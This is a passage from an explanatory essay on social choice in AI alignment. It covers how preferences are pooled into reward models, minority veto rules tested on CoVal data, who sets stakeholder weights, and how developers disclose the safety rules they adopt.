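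Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise a weighted sum of utilities while limiting the harm to any individual or group, assuming that each person's utility is itself a weighted sum of known features of the outputs. For example, requiring every group's average score to be at least 4 rules out the uneven chatbot, whatever the weights. A special case is to protect the worst-off person as far as possible, which applies the maximin rule across people instead of across one person's possible utility functions.

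*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that developers who pool everyone's feedback to train one reward model are using an aggregation rule, even if they never chose it. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, pooling can give minorities too little weight. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) collects conditions under which such training methods provably violate properties people want from a collective decision.

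One alternative, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and follows their preferences. With two systems, this is a lottery that sends each system a share of requests equal to the share of people who prefer it. Unlike the hospital in the halfway example, nobody can gain by lying about their favourite. But if 5% of people prefer a system that everyone else considers dangerous, that system gets 5% of requests.

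### Votes and vetoes

A majority vote on what is acceptable would remove that version, but it would also let 51% of people impose serious harm on the other 49%. Dong and colleagues give minorities a limited veto. A group with a share q of the voters can block an option if they all disapprove of it and all rank more than a share 1 − q of the options above it. With ten options, 30% of voters can therefore block an option they all disapprove of if they all rank at least eight others above it. With four options, a group needs more than a quarter of the voters to block anything.

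This veto protects people who share an objection, but not the same number of people with different objections, even if each of them would suffer as much. The veto also isn't enough by itself, because it can let through an option that most voters reject. In 52 of the 319 cases from the CoVal data, it let through a reply that fewer than half of the voters approved, and in 50 cases a plain majority rule let through a reply that a minority should have been able to block.

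To avoid both failures, Dong and colleagues compare the size of a blocking group with the number of people who approve of the option, rather than with the total number of voters. A majority can then block anything it disapproves of. A minority of 10% can block about 11% of the options, and a minority of 30% about 43%, even if everyone else approves.

These percentages depend on the list of options. If five of the ten options are slight variations on a reply that the 30% minority finds harmful, the basic veto can remove only two of them. Whoever writes the list can weaken the veto by adding near copies. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) extends the veto to an unlimited supply of AI-written statements, using random samples of statements and voters. This makes it harder to pad a short list, but the result still depends on how the AI system generates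 the statements.

### Who sets the weights

Even when every stakeholder gets equal weight, someone must decide who counts as a stakeholder, and that decision affects how much weight each interest receives. In the chatbot example, a regulator acting for millions of people counts the same as one hospital. If the hospital split into ten clinics with the same limit, minimising rejections would count that limit ten times and the regulator's once. Teh and Goldberg extend most of their results on distances to unequal weights, but leave the choice of weights to others.

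Small technical decisions can also set weights. To score replies with the full CoVal data, Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one that a single participant wrote and rated equally highly. A shorter version of the data keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and they acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in their sample. They present both versions as tools for studying disagreement rather than as a verdict on what people want.

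*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding the weights democratically as well, for instance through a council that deliberates with advice from experts. This takes the decision away from the company whose product is at stake, although choosing the council's members still requires some prior decision about who counts. The paper counts everyone affected as a stakeholder, which matters for harms such as fraud, where the victims may never have used the system.

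Current practice gives the public less power than that. In 2025 OpenAI collected views from over 1,000 people on how its models should behave, but the company decided which of the resulting changes to make. It adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside as impractical or contrary to its principles.

A developer who keeps that power can at least disclose how they used it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting what a safety rule excludes, who defined it, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. For the chatbot, the developer would publish the 87.5% share, give the regulator's cap as the reason, and say that the hospital's patients will get more refusals than the hospital considers acceptable.
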